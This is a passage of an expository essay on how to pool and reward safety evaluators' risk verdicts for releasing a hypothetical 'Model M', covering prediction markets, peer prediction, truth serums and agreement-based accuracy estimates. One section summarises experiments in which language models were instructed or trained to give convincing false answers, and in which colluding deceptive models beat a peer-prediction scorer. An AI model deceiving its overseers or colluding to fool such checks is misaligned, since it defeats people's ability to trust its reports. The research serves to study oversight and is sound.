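The simple average did much worse than the market price, but more than half of that gap disappeared when the researchers dropped old forecasts. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and a simple average gives a three-month-old forecast the same weight as a new one. Averaging the verdicts of five evaluators who all report in the same week avoids this problem.

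The full algorithm's advantage over the price was not statistically significant. Averaging the algorithm's output with the price did significantly better than the price alone, so the traders' stated beliefs contained information that the price did not reflect. A limitation for a safety panel is that the traders could see the market when they stated their beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that people who had never seen a price would have done as well.

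The algorithm also relied on past seasons. Its weights could make the best forecaster count 10,000 times as much as the worst, and its extremising factor of two came from the previous year's data. Applying that factor to the five verdicts on Model M would turn an average of 0.21 into 0.07 and let the developer release the model.

### Long waits

Prices did worst when the outcome was far away. Dana and colleagues estimated that even when buyers' and sellers' offers were close together, prices were better than the combined beliefs only in roughly the last three months before a question resolved. Prices were worse still when the gap between offers was wide. The contract on Model M would run for fifteen months, so if the same pattern held, its price would be no better than the evaluators' combined beliefs for most of that time.

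A prediction market can overstate the risk of a rare disaster several times over without anybody making a mistake, partly because traders don't want to tie up their money. Suppose everyone knows the true risk is 1% and the price is 3 cents. Correcting the price means paying 97 cents now for a contract against the disaster that will be worth 99 cents on average in fifteen months, a return of about 1.6% a year. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere wouldn't bother until the price reached nearly 6 cents. An organiser can reduce the problem by paying interest on traders' deposits, or by asking about short planned tests instead.

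### Football without stale forecasts

If old forecasts explain much of the simple average's poor showing, the average should do better when everyone reports on the same day. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) provides a test by comparing two betting markets with a contest in which 1,966 people gave probabilities for American football games. Contestants had to answer by noon on the day of the game, and the researchers took the market prices from the same time.

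| Method | Mean Brier gap, 210 games | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.2114 | −0.614 |
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.2118 | −0.612 |
| Simple average | 0.2174 | −0.626 |
| Equally weighted logarithmic pool | 0.2250 | −0.655 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Weighting contestants by their past scores had little effect, and adding people with bad records to the simple average didn't make it worse. The logarithmic pool did worse because weaker contestants often reported probabilities of 0 or 1.

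An earlier study by Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared the same markets with the same contest and found the markets significantly better. The contest's published average counted every missing forecast as 0.50. When Chen and colleagues left the missing forecasts out, the difference was no longer significant. An organiser should likewise leave out an evaluator who abstains. If E declined to answer and the organiser entered 0.50, which no evaluator believed, the average for Model M would be 0.19 instead of 0.11, and the release would be blocked.

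The play-money market did as well as the real-money one. That is useful because evaluators who refuse payments contingent on their findings might still agree to compete for points. But football fans enjoy competing this way, and it isn't clear that a busy evaluation team would.

### Thin markets and elite forecasters

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two market designs by randomly assigning more than 1,300 forecasters to either a continuous double auction or a market with Hanson's rule. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions. Hanson's rule was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 for the auction, again on the scale from 0 to 2. The auction trailed most on questions with fewer than a hundred traders, and soon after a question opened, when few people had placed orders.

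This is what Hanson predicted, and an organiser who wants a market should use his rule. But the typical question in this experiment had about 75 or 80 traders, so even its thin markets had many more participants than a safety panel would.

The following season, the researchers compared ordinary forecasters with elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. Some forecasters of each kind used a market with Hanson's rule and others used a team poll. Everyone worked on the same 136 questions.

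| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Who made the forecasts mattered far more than how they were combined. The 122 elite traders easily beat 404 ordinary ones, while the difference between markets and fully weighted polls was not significant. Even a simple average of two elite teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, scored 0.176. Among elite forecasters, the simple average did slightly better than the market, but that comparison isn't quite fair because they partly chose which system to join and team members could share information.

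The market might have done better with a smaller b, which would have let traders move prices with less money. Each trader started the season with $10,000 in play money, and contracts paid $100. Moving a price from $50 to about $60 cost roughly $5,500, more than half of a new trader's money, so traders may have been unable to push prices as far as they wanted. When the researchers extremised the elite market's prices by a factor taken from earlier data, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161.

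Market earnings are a noisy guide to which evaluators to trust. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and only 0.20 in the markets, because one large, lucky bet can lift a trader's ranking for the whole season. The top traders were as good as the top poll forecasters when the researchers later put them in the same poll. But finding that top 2% took more than a thousand people and about a hundred questions a season, and few organisers will have that many evaluators to choose from.

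### Betting on whether studies replicate

Safety evaluation is more like predicting whether a published experiment will replicate than like predicting geopolitics or football. In replication forecasting, specialists read a technical report, judge whether its claim is sound, and later find out whether other researchers get the same result with new data.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers answered a survey before seeing any market prices, then traded on the same studies in markets that used Hanson's rule. The market correctly predicted whether the study would replicate in 75 of 103 cases (73%), using 50% as the cutoff, and the average survey answer did so in 66%. A poster by Gordon (2019) gives Brier scores of 0.192 for the market and 0.205 for the survey, where lower is better.

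Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that the market overestimated the share of studies that would replicate by 14 percentage points and the survey by 12, so trading did not remove the specialists' shared optimism.

The paper also mentions a much quicker method, which is to sort the studies by p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Among the pooled studies, 74% of those with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Sorting them this way would have taken an afternoon and predicted replication almost as well as the market did.

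Chandrashekar and colleagues then ran their own test on 28 well-known psychology experiments. Between 37 and 56 people traded on each one, with $50 apiece to bet. The market and the survey each got 18 of the 28 right. The market's prices correlated somewhat better with the outcomes (0.43 against 0.26 for the survey). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.22 against the survey's 0.24, and answering 0.50 every time would have scored 0.25. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small improvement over a survey is worth the extra cost. They add that the survey may have benefited from coming first, because people who know they are about to bet may think harder.

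The largest project of this kind is SCORE, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2019. Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Replication Markets used surveys and a market, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates mathematically. *Replication Markets* (2020) explains that only about a hundred of the papers were due for a direct replication, so most contracts were on studies that nobody would repeat.

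*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and 33 co-authors, 2026) compares both SCORE teams' predictions with the results of 37 replications. Each team had an AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets classified 73% of the papers correctly, the same share as in earlier markets, and repliCATS classified 68% correctly, a difference of about two papers. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, had written in *Predicting replicability* (2021) that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the earlier markets had given traders no feedback.

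SCORE also included a market whose traders were all computer programs. Neither that market nor two other automated methods consistently predicted which claims would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). This result doesn't show whether the trading or the programs caused the failure. Automated forecasts have since improved. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round of a later public contest scored better than a constant forecast of 0.50, but all fifteen teams in the second round did with their best model.

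### How much better than an average

Most of these experiments allow a direct comparison between a market and a simple average. Halving the tournament scores puts them all on the scale used for Model M.

| Experiment | Questions | Market's advantage over the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics, same traders (Dana and colleagues) | 113 | 0.028 |
| Geopolitics, ordinary forecasters (Atanasov and colleagues) | 136 | 0.007 |
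| Geopolitics, elite forecasters (Atanasov and colleagues) | 136 | −0.004 |
| Football (Chen and colleagues) | 210 | 0.006 |
| Replication, four projects (Gordon) | 103 | 0.013 |
| Replication, 28 classic experiments (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 28 | 0.02 |

The market did better in five of the six rows, so it probably has a small edge. The largest figure is the least relevant, because it includes the penalty for stale forecasts. Under the assumptions used earlier, it takes about 784 questions to confirm an advantage of 0.01, and each of these experiments had less than a third that many.

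### Markets with five traders

Every market in that table had dozens of traders or more. In Dana and colleagues' market, ten of the 535 people accounted for 44% of the shares ordered, but they still had hundreds of others to trade with.

The best-known laboratory work on very small groups is a 2010 comparison of markets with other methods by Paul Healy and colleagues. Dana and colleagues cite it as showing that an *iterated poll* beats a market when the information is complex and participants are few. In such a poll, people report a probability, see what the group said, and report again. Atanasov and colleagues cite it as evidence that markets can function with few forecasters. Both can be true, but a safety panel is small and has complicated evidence, and the poll did better under those conditions.

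Hanson's rule guarantees that a small market always has a price, but that price may not combine the evaluators' beliefs. If the five evaluators have plenty of money, don't change their beliefs as others trade, and trade once each, the closing price is the belief of whoever trades last, which is 0.05 if A goes last and 0.60 if E does.

### What evaluators learn from the price

A market works best when traders draw the right conclusions from the price. Take the earlier example of two evaluators whose separate tests each point to 0.20 but together point to 0.06. The first evaluator moves the price to 0.20. The second works out from the price what the first must have found, combines that with its own result and moves the price to 0.06. If the second evaluator knows that both ran the same test, it should leave the price at 0.20.

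The best argument for a market among evaluators is that they may know how much their evidence overlaps even though the organiser doesn't. The market loses this advantage if they all keep their methods secret, because the second evaluator then has to guess at the overlap, just as the organiser would.

When traders guess badly, the order in which they trade affects the final price. Suppose each evaluator after the first moves the price halfway to their own belief. If they trade in the order A, B, C, D, E, the price ends at 0.37. With the same evidence but the reverse order, it ends at 0.11, and the developer releases the model.

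The verdicts also lose the independence that made them worth collecting. Once B and C have seen a price of 0.10, their agreement on 0.10 might mean that they each reached that answer through their own investigation, or that they both deferred to the price. The organiser also can't use their later errors to estimate how correlated their independent judgements would be, because seeing the price has made their verdicts more alike.

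When the price is visible, E can also see exactly how far to raise it before the organiser blocks the release and cancels the contracts. Suppose the price is 0.11 and b is 1,000. E expects to make $168 by pushing the price to 0.15 and stopping there, but nobody can tell from that price whether E believes 0.16 or 0.60. Traders willing to lose money to change the decision would be a further problem.

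An organiser who still wants a market can collect sealed verdicts first and open trading afterwards, as the replication projects did with their surveys. The sealed verdicts remain independent, and the organiser can average them as before. If their average is 0.21 and the price then climbs to 0.40, some evaluators have changed their minds or E has spent a lot of money. The organiser can check the trading records to see which evaluators bought, and ask them why.

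## Scoring verdicts when no outcome will be observed

A prediction market can't pay its traders until somebody knows whether the incident happened. If the organiser blocks Model M and can't afford a later audit, nobody will ever know, and the organiser has only the verdicts to work with.

The organiser still has to pay evaluators in a way that makes honesty their best strategy and, separately, work out whose verdicts deserve more weight. Even if a payment scheme made all five evaluators honest, the organiser wouldn't know whether E is better informed than A. Nor would estimating E's past reliability accurately give E a reason to be honest about the next model.

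### Paying evaluators for predicting one another

*Peer prediction* scores a report by how well it helps to predict someone else's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed such a scheme for product reviews, academic refereeing and similar work. One of their reasons was that a member of an admissions committee who can veto a student can always make the outcome match a bad rating. This applies directly to an organiser who blocks releases.

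Their main example can be put in safety terms. Suppose half of all models are dangerous. A test comes back clean for 85% of safe models and 45% of dangerous ones, so 65% of all tests are clean. Two evaluators test Model M separately, and each reports "clean" or "problem".

Paying two evaluators simply for agreeing can give them a reason to misreport. An evaluator whose test finds a problem still thinks there is a 54% chance that the other's test came back clean, so it expects to earn more by reporting "clean".

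Miller and colleagues avoid this by having the organiser turn each report into a prediction. If the first evaluator reports "clean", the organiser calculates a 71% chance that the second will also report "clean". If the first reports "problem", the figure is 54%. The organiser then pays the first evaluator the log score of that prediction. An evaluator who has found a problem, and who trusts the other to be honest, expects

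0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

from reporting it, and

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

from reporting "clean". (The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Honesty wins because the log score is proper. An honest report makes the organiser predict exactly what the evaluator believes about the other's report, while a false one makes the organiser predict something else. The argument works for any proper scoring rule, provided that different test results lead to different predictions.

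The organiser has to know how common dangerous models are and how often the test misses them, and the evaluators have to accept the same figures. An organiser who knew this would hardly need seed questions. The incentive is also weak, because at $1,000 a point, hiding the problem costs the evaluator only $60 to $70. An evaluator who wants the developer's next contract might accept that loss.

### When everyone reports "clean"

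The calculation assumes that the other evaluator is honest. If the other evaluator instead always reports "clean", reporting "clean" scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and reporting "problem" scores ln 0.54, or −0.62. An evaluator then scores best by reporting "clean" whatever the test shows.

Game theorists call a set of strategies an *equilibrium* if nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Honesty is an equilibrium here, but so are always reporting "clean" and always reporting "problem". Two honest evaluators average −0.63 each. They would both score higher if they always reported "clean", and they wouldn't have to run the test. They needn't conspire to do this, because "clean" is an obvious report for each to expect from the other. Always reporting "problem" scores lower than honesty.

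Shared errors can give even well-meaning evaluators a reason to report dishonestly. Suppose A, B, C and D all rely on the developer's test results, and E discovers that those results are faulty. E believes that Model M is dangerous but is 90% sure that the evaluator it is compared with will report "clean". E then expects about 0.2 more from reporting "clean" than from reporting the problem, roughly three times the expected gain from honesty in the original example. With these payments, E should report the problem only if it puts the chance of the other reporting "clean" below 63%. E's expected loss from contradicting the others grows as E becomes more certain that they have made a mistake.

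### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the bias towards consensus by asking a second question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. Answers score well if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In the basic formula, the score for an answer is

ln (share who gave the answer / average predicted share),

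where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

Suppose the organiser asks the five evaluators whether the risk from Model M is above 0.15. D and E, who make up 40% of the panel, say yes. If the panel had predicted that 20% would say yes, D and E would each score ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69, despite being in the minority. The other three would each score ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.29.

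The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who finds a model alarming has some reason to think others will too, so they should predict more "alarming" verdicts than someone who doesn't. Prelec shows that under his assumptions, truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in a minority.

The original guarantee applies to large groups. In a panel of five, each evaluator's own answer is 20% of the total, so an evaluator makes money by giving any answer that the group expected less than 20% of the time. The organiser would have to exclude each evaluator's own answer when scoring that evaluator, or the scheme would pay people for reporting dangers they had made up.

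### Agreement beyond chance

If evaluators judge many models, the organiser can subtract the agreement that would happen anyway. In a payment scheme that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, two evaluators earn one point if they agree about Model M. They lose one point if the first evaluator's report on another model matches the second evaluator's report on a third model.

With the test described above, honest evaluators agree about the same model 62.5% of the time and about different models 54.5% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.08, on average. If both always report "clean", they agree in both comparisons and earn nothing. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes this general approach, which needs many similar questions, as the most common way to make uninformative reports unprofitable.

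This payment rule doesn't stop evaluators from relying on the same source. Suppose the developer publishes its own risk rating for each model and rates half of them "high". If both evaluators copy the rating, they always agree about the same model and agree about different models half the time, so they earn 0.5 a question, six times what they would earn by testing the models honestly. The rule would also reward five evaluators who all believed a false statement in the developer's report.

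Little experimental evidence shows how often people fall into these equilibria. Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests of such schemes as limited, with mixed results.

### Using a small language model as the judge of helpfulness

The most ambitious recent test used language models instead of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ask several models, the *participants*, the same question. Another model, the *expert*, tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, called the *source*, earns

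log P(other answer, given the source's answer) − log P(other answer),

where P is the expert's probability. The participants take turns as the source, and the organiser adds up their scores.

In the two-evaluator example, a "problem" report from the source raises the chance that the other evaluator reports "problem" from 35% to 46%. The source earns a little under 0.3 if the other evaluator does report "problem" and loses about 0.19 if the other reports "clean". When everyone always reports "clean", the expert learns to expect it, so the source's answer doesn't improve the prediction and everyone earns zero.

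On average, the score equals the *mutual information* between two answers, which is how much the expert learns about one from seeing the other. Distorting an answer can't increase its mutual information with the others. Qiu and colleagues use this to show that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. Participants therefore can't do better than honesty in an equilibrium where they all report "everything is clean". The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

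A second theorem covers people or models with different starting beliefs. It says that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. The number needed of each is

(16v/ε) × log(v/ε + a/δ),

where ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, a is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The quantity v combines how strongly one answer can predict another with how far starting beliefs can differ. For a yes-or-no question with v = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 626 participants and 626 experts. It is a worst-case bound and smaller groups may do fine, but it offers nothing to a panel of five.

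### What the language-model experiments found

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. All had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results.

In the training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was first made less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then retrained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. Four copies of Llama had written the answers, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a 135-million-parameter model. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged each answer directly.

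The largest models appeared only in a ranking test, which involved no deliberate deception. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and the larger ones tended to get higher scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert.

The deception tests used participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Some copies were told to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. A model judging the participants directly did worse than random guessing at telling deceptive models from honest ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. A similar pattern appeared with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

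A weak expert can be an advantage because it can't answer the question itself and has to rely on the source's answer to predict the other participant. A misleading source therefore does more damage and loses more points than it would with a strong expert, which can often work out the answer alone and gains little from the source. The next table shows the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each method's scores and whether an answer was correct.

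| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct judging with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter judge was about as capable as the best of them. An organiser with a judge that strong should let it judge directly.

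Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it means the organiser still needs some of these seed questions.

Single scores were noisy. When one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered together, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the model. Scores correlated with accuracy much more strongly in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82) than in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge. Judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate probably resembles the humanities enough for the weak correlation there to be a concern.

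### Where the experiments stop

The deception tests show that the scores can often separate models told to lie from models told to be honest. They don't show that a model trying to maximise its score would answer honestly, because the lying models were following instructions and gained nothing from a better score. The training experiment comes closer to showing this, since the score determined what the model learned, but three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest.

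The theorems cover one participant deviating alone, not collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Results were better with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, although they were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. On a safety panel, four evaluators who share a mistaken belief could be hard for the expert to distinguish from four who are colluding.

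The method also needs more than a number from each evaluator. Typical answers in these experiments were 300 to 1,000 words and included the reasoning, which supplied most of the text that the expert had to predict. If evaluators keep their reasoning secret, the organiser can apply the formula only to the bare verdicts, and nobody has tested how well that works. The scores are also relative, so they can rank D above B but don't give a probability that Model M will cause an incident.

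### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a scheme that combines the reports as well as rewarding honesty. In their market, evaluators arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few evaluators get a flat fee, and the organiser pays everyone else as if the final forecast were the truth. An evaluator who moves the forecast from p to q earns

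f ln(q/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where f is the final forecast. If E moves the forecast from 0.10 to 0.60 and the market closes at 0.60, E earns 0.75. If later evaluators bring it back to 0.10, E loses 0.55. An evaluator who just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a panel that always agrees with the first number gets no reward for it.

The final forecast can replace the unobserved outcome in scoring because the last evaluator has seen everyone else's reports. If those reports were honest, each evaluator should expect the final forecast to equal their own on average, because an evaluator who expected later evidence to raise the probability should have raised it already.

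An evaluator might still gain by exaggerating, because the exaggeration can influence the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by ensuring that enough independent evidence arrives between each paid evaluator and the last one to outweigh that influence. They prove that strict honesty is then an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and has evidence with independent errors.

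For the test that comes back clean for 85% of safe models and 45% of dangerous ones, their formula gives 38 further evaluators after each paid one as enough. Fewer might also work, but under the formula nobody on a panel of five could be paid. Adding more evaluators wouldn't help if they all used the developer's faulty results. The final forecast would repeat the same mistake with many evaluators supporting it, and E would lose money for having noticed the mistake.

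### Letting evaluators explain themselves

Forecasts alone may also fail to combine what evaluators know. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example that fits a safety investigation. Suppose a strange entry in Model M's logs has three equally likely explanations: a harmless bug, tampering with the monitoring, or a stolen password. One evaluator has ruled out tampering and another has ruled out a stolen password. Each gives the harmless explanation a probability of 0.50, though together they have enough evidence to be certain of it.

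Publishing the two probabilities and asking the evaluators again may not help. If they assume they ruled out different things, both move to 1. If they assume they ruled out the same thing, both stay at 0.50. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, both settle on 0.69. An organiser who sees only the final number can't tell which assumption produced it.

Osipov and Osipov therefore add a chat to a play-money market, so that traders can explain what they know. The market settles by a random draw in which a contract that closes at 0.30 has a 30% chance of paying out. They argue that the market can easily reach an equilibrium in which traders share their information and the price reflects it. They also cite an experiment about the order in which three genes activate one another. The market failed to combine traders' information in half the cases when they had to learn from prices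 alone, but the price matched the correct probability every time when all the information was public.

The chat seems more useful than the settlement rule. The draw does not depend on whether Model M is safe, so if everyone expects the price to close at 0.05, that is the right price to pay whether or not the model is safe. If evaluators can discuss their evidence, the organiser could ask to read it too.

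### A market that settles on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that is settled using evidence from its traders, who can submit a forecast, evidence or both. The main example is a market on which language model is best at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Once the market has collected a fixed number of pieces, it counts how many support each possible result and draws the winner by a lottery in which results with more support have better odds.

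The payments follow Hanson's rule, except that the constant b falls as good evidence accumulates, so traders can earn money by submitting evidence without betting on the result. Suppose the price is 0.21 and E submits evidence that lowers b from 1,000 to 900 without changing the forecast. E earns $156 if the market settles on an incident and $24 if it doesn't. The expected payment is largest when the price is near one half, where evidence is most needed. Hossain and colleagues prove that the organiser's total loss is limited and that no trader can gain more than a small amount by withholding evidence.

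Under that second guarantee, the evidence has little effect on the result. A trader who submits evidence also influences the result, so the lottery must be random enough to make that influence unimportant. Suppose the market settles after 100 pieces of evidence and one trader holds 20 of them. To keep this trader from shifting either result's chance by more than 2.5 percentage points, the paper's formula requires a lottery so random that "dangerous" has only a 52.5% chance of winning when 70 pieces point to it and 30 point to "safe". Even if all 100 pieces pointed to "dangerous", its chance would be 56%.

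A price that can barely move from 50% is useless to someone with a threshold of 0.15. Hossain and colleagues accept that settlement becomes less decisive, but reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence directly. That is fair, but the scheme then becomes a way of buying evidence, and the organiser still has to turn that evidence into a probability. The scheme also treats a hundred pieces of evidence as equally important, which may suit test questions for language models better than a safety investigation.

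Somebody must also check that the evidence is genuine. Hossain and colleagues considered and rejected peer prediction for this, because the peers might hold contracts of their own and approve only the evidence that helps them. They propose a language model as the judge, with traders able to stake money on challenging its decisions. Direct judges did badly against larger deceptive models in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, so the design may have to rely heavily on these challenges. Hossain and colleagues provide proofs and a design but report no experiments.

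### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The organiser cannot learn from any of the payment schemes whom to trust on the next model. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard way to estimate accuracy when the true answers are unknown. They were working on medical records, where clinicians may record different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is true.

A simplified version shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose evaluators call each model either safe or dangerous, are equally accurate on both kinds, and make independent errors. If one is right with probability a and another with probability b, then

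2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

With three evaluators, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Suppose D and E agree on 74% of models, B and E on 66%, and B and D on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For E,

(2e − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so e is 0.90. The same calculation gives 80% for D and 70% for B, without a single observed outcome. The equations fit equally well if E is right only 10% of the time, D 20% and B 30%, so the organiser has to assume that the evaluators are better than chance.

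Dawid and Skene's full method lets each evaluator have different error rates on safe and dangerous models. It starts with a rough guess at each model's true status, such as the majority verdict, and estimates each evaluator's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

The equations give correct accuracies only if the evaluators' errors are independent among models with the same true status. Suppose B and C use the same test results, always agree and are right 70% of the time, while E is still right 90% of the time. B and C agree on 100% of models, and each agrees with E on 66%. The equations now give an accuracy of 100% for B and C and only 66% for E. An organiser who weighted verdicts by these estimates would ignore the best evaluator on the panel.

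This worry has empirical support, since a method of this kind did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on Kohli's panel of language models.

Small samples make these estimates unreliable even when errors are independent. With forty models, the standard error of B and D's 62% agreement rate is about 8 percentage points. An observed rate 8 points higher would lower the estimate of E's accuracy from 90% to 81%, and one 8 points lower would raise it above 100%. Dangerous models are also presumably rare. If one model in twenty is dangerous, forty models include about two, far too few to estimate how often anyone misses them.

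The hidden category also may not be the one the organiser cares about. If the evaluators all respond mainly to whether a model behaves well in tests, the method will estimate how accurately each of them detects good test behaviour, and will report this as accuracy about safety. When two evaluators on a small panel agree surprisingly often, it is better to ask what evidence they share than to trust them more.

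### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy adapted the truth serum to choose an answer instead of paying for one. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone else to say yes. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most people to get it wrong. More people therefore answer "no" than the group predicted, so the rule picks "no".

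Suppose 40% of evaluators would call Model M dangerous if it were dangerous, and 10% would if it were safe. Everyone knows these two figures but nobody is sure which case applies, so each evaluator predicts a share of "dangerous" votes between 10% and 40%. If the model is dangerous, the actual share is 40%, above the average prediction, and if it is safe, the actual share is 10%, below the average prediction. The majority votes "safe" in both cases, but comparing the actual share with the average prediction gives the right answer each time.

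Prelec and his colleagues tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, on dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant, and on the prices of artworks. Over 490 questions, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. The dermatologists most resemble a safety panel, since they were specialists judging a possible danger. But the right answers to all these questions were eventually known, and the groups were much larger than five.

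In the example, D and E put the risk above 0.15, so 40% of the panel considers Model M too dangerous to release. If the evaluators had predicted on average that 20% would think so, the rule would select D and E's verdict over the majority's. With five people, one changed vote moves the share by 20 points and could reverse the result. The rule also gives a yes or no, but the organiser wanted a probability. And it can't correct the verdict if all five evaluators have missed the same flaw, because they will all vote "safe" and correctly predict that the others will too.

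The extra question is still worth asking because it takes almost no effort. Suppose E reports 0.60 and predicts that the others will average 0.12, close to the actual 0.1125. E evidently understands what the others think and disagrees anyway, as someone who had found a flaw in their shared evidence would. If E had predicted an average of 0.55, E would not know that this view was unusual, and the organiser might reasonably check first whether E had misread a log file.

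## How evaluators gain by misreporting, and what limits it

E may instead have reported 0.60 dishonestly, because E also works for a rival developer who wants the organiser to block Model M. A may likewise hope for more work from the developer who wants to release it. Proper scores and wagers make honesty the best strategy only for evaluators who have nothing else to gain from their reports. Some evaluators have a stake in the decision, some want to win a prize, some secretly work together, and some, as described earlier, exaggerate to gain weight on later questions.

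### A stake in the decision

Suppose the organiser pays an evaluator $k times one minus the Brier gap and gives it a weight of w in a linear pool. The evaluator believes the risk is p, reports r, and gains $B per unit reduction in the combined probability. This gain can arise without a bribe. For example, the evaluator may expect $400 of follow-up work if the developer releases the model, and think that each 0.01 reduction in the combined probability raises the chance of release by five percentage points. Each 0.01 reduction is then worth $20 to the evaluator, so B is $2,000.

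Leaving out everything that r doesn't affect, the evaluator's expected gain is

−k(r − p)² − wBr.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

r = p − wB/(2k).

With k at $1,000, B at $2,000 and a weight of 0.2, the evaluator reports 0.20 less than it believes, so a belief of 0.25 becomes a report of 0.05. The lie costs it $40 in expected score and earns it $80. If all five evaluators had this interest, A, B, C and D would report 0 and E would report 0.40, making the simple average 0.08 instead of 0.21.

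More weight means more reason to shade. An evaluator with twice the weight shades twice as far, and each unit of shading moves the combined probability twice as much, so the total effect is four times as large. If everyone has the same interest and nobody's report reaches 0, the combined probability falls by

(B/2k) × (sum of the squared weights).

That sum is smallest when the weights are equal, at 0.20 for a panel of five. It is 0.30 with the weights from Cooke's method in the earlier example, so the same outside interest would distort the weighted pool about one and a half times as much as the simple average. Weighting has to improve accuracy enough to make up for this extra distortion.

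Evaluators shade their reports less regularly when they know how the others will report. A small lie that leaves the decision unchanged earns them nothing, but a large one that changes it may be worth telling. An evaluator who gains L dollars from a release will move its report by up to √(L/k). To limit that shift to 0.05 for an evaluator hoping for a $100,000 contract, the organiser would need to set k at $40 million.

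### Deducting the stake from the payment

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, suggests paying a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. His example is a division head who forecasts demand for a new product and would gain influence if the company developed it. If A would gain $400 from a release, the organiser deducts $400 from A's payment whenever it releases the model. A then has no reason to prefer either decision. Boutilier proves that any payment rule that keeps a single interested expert honest must include such a deduction.

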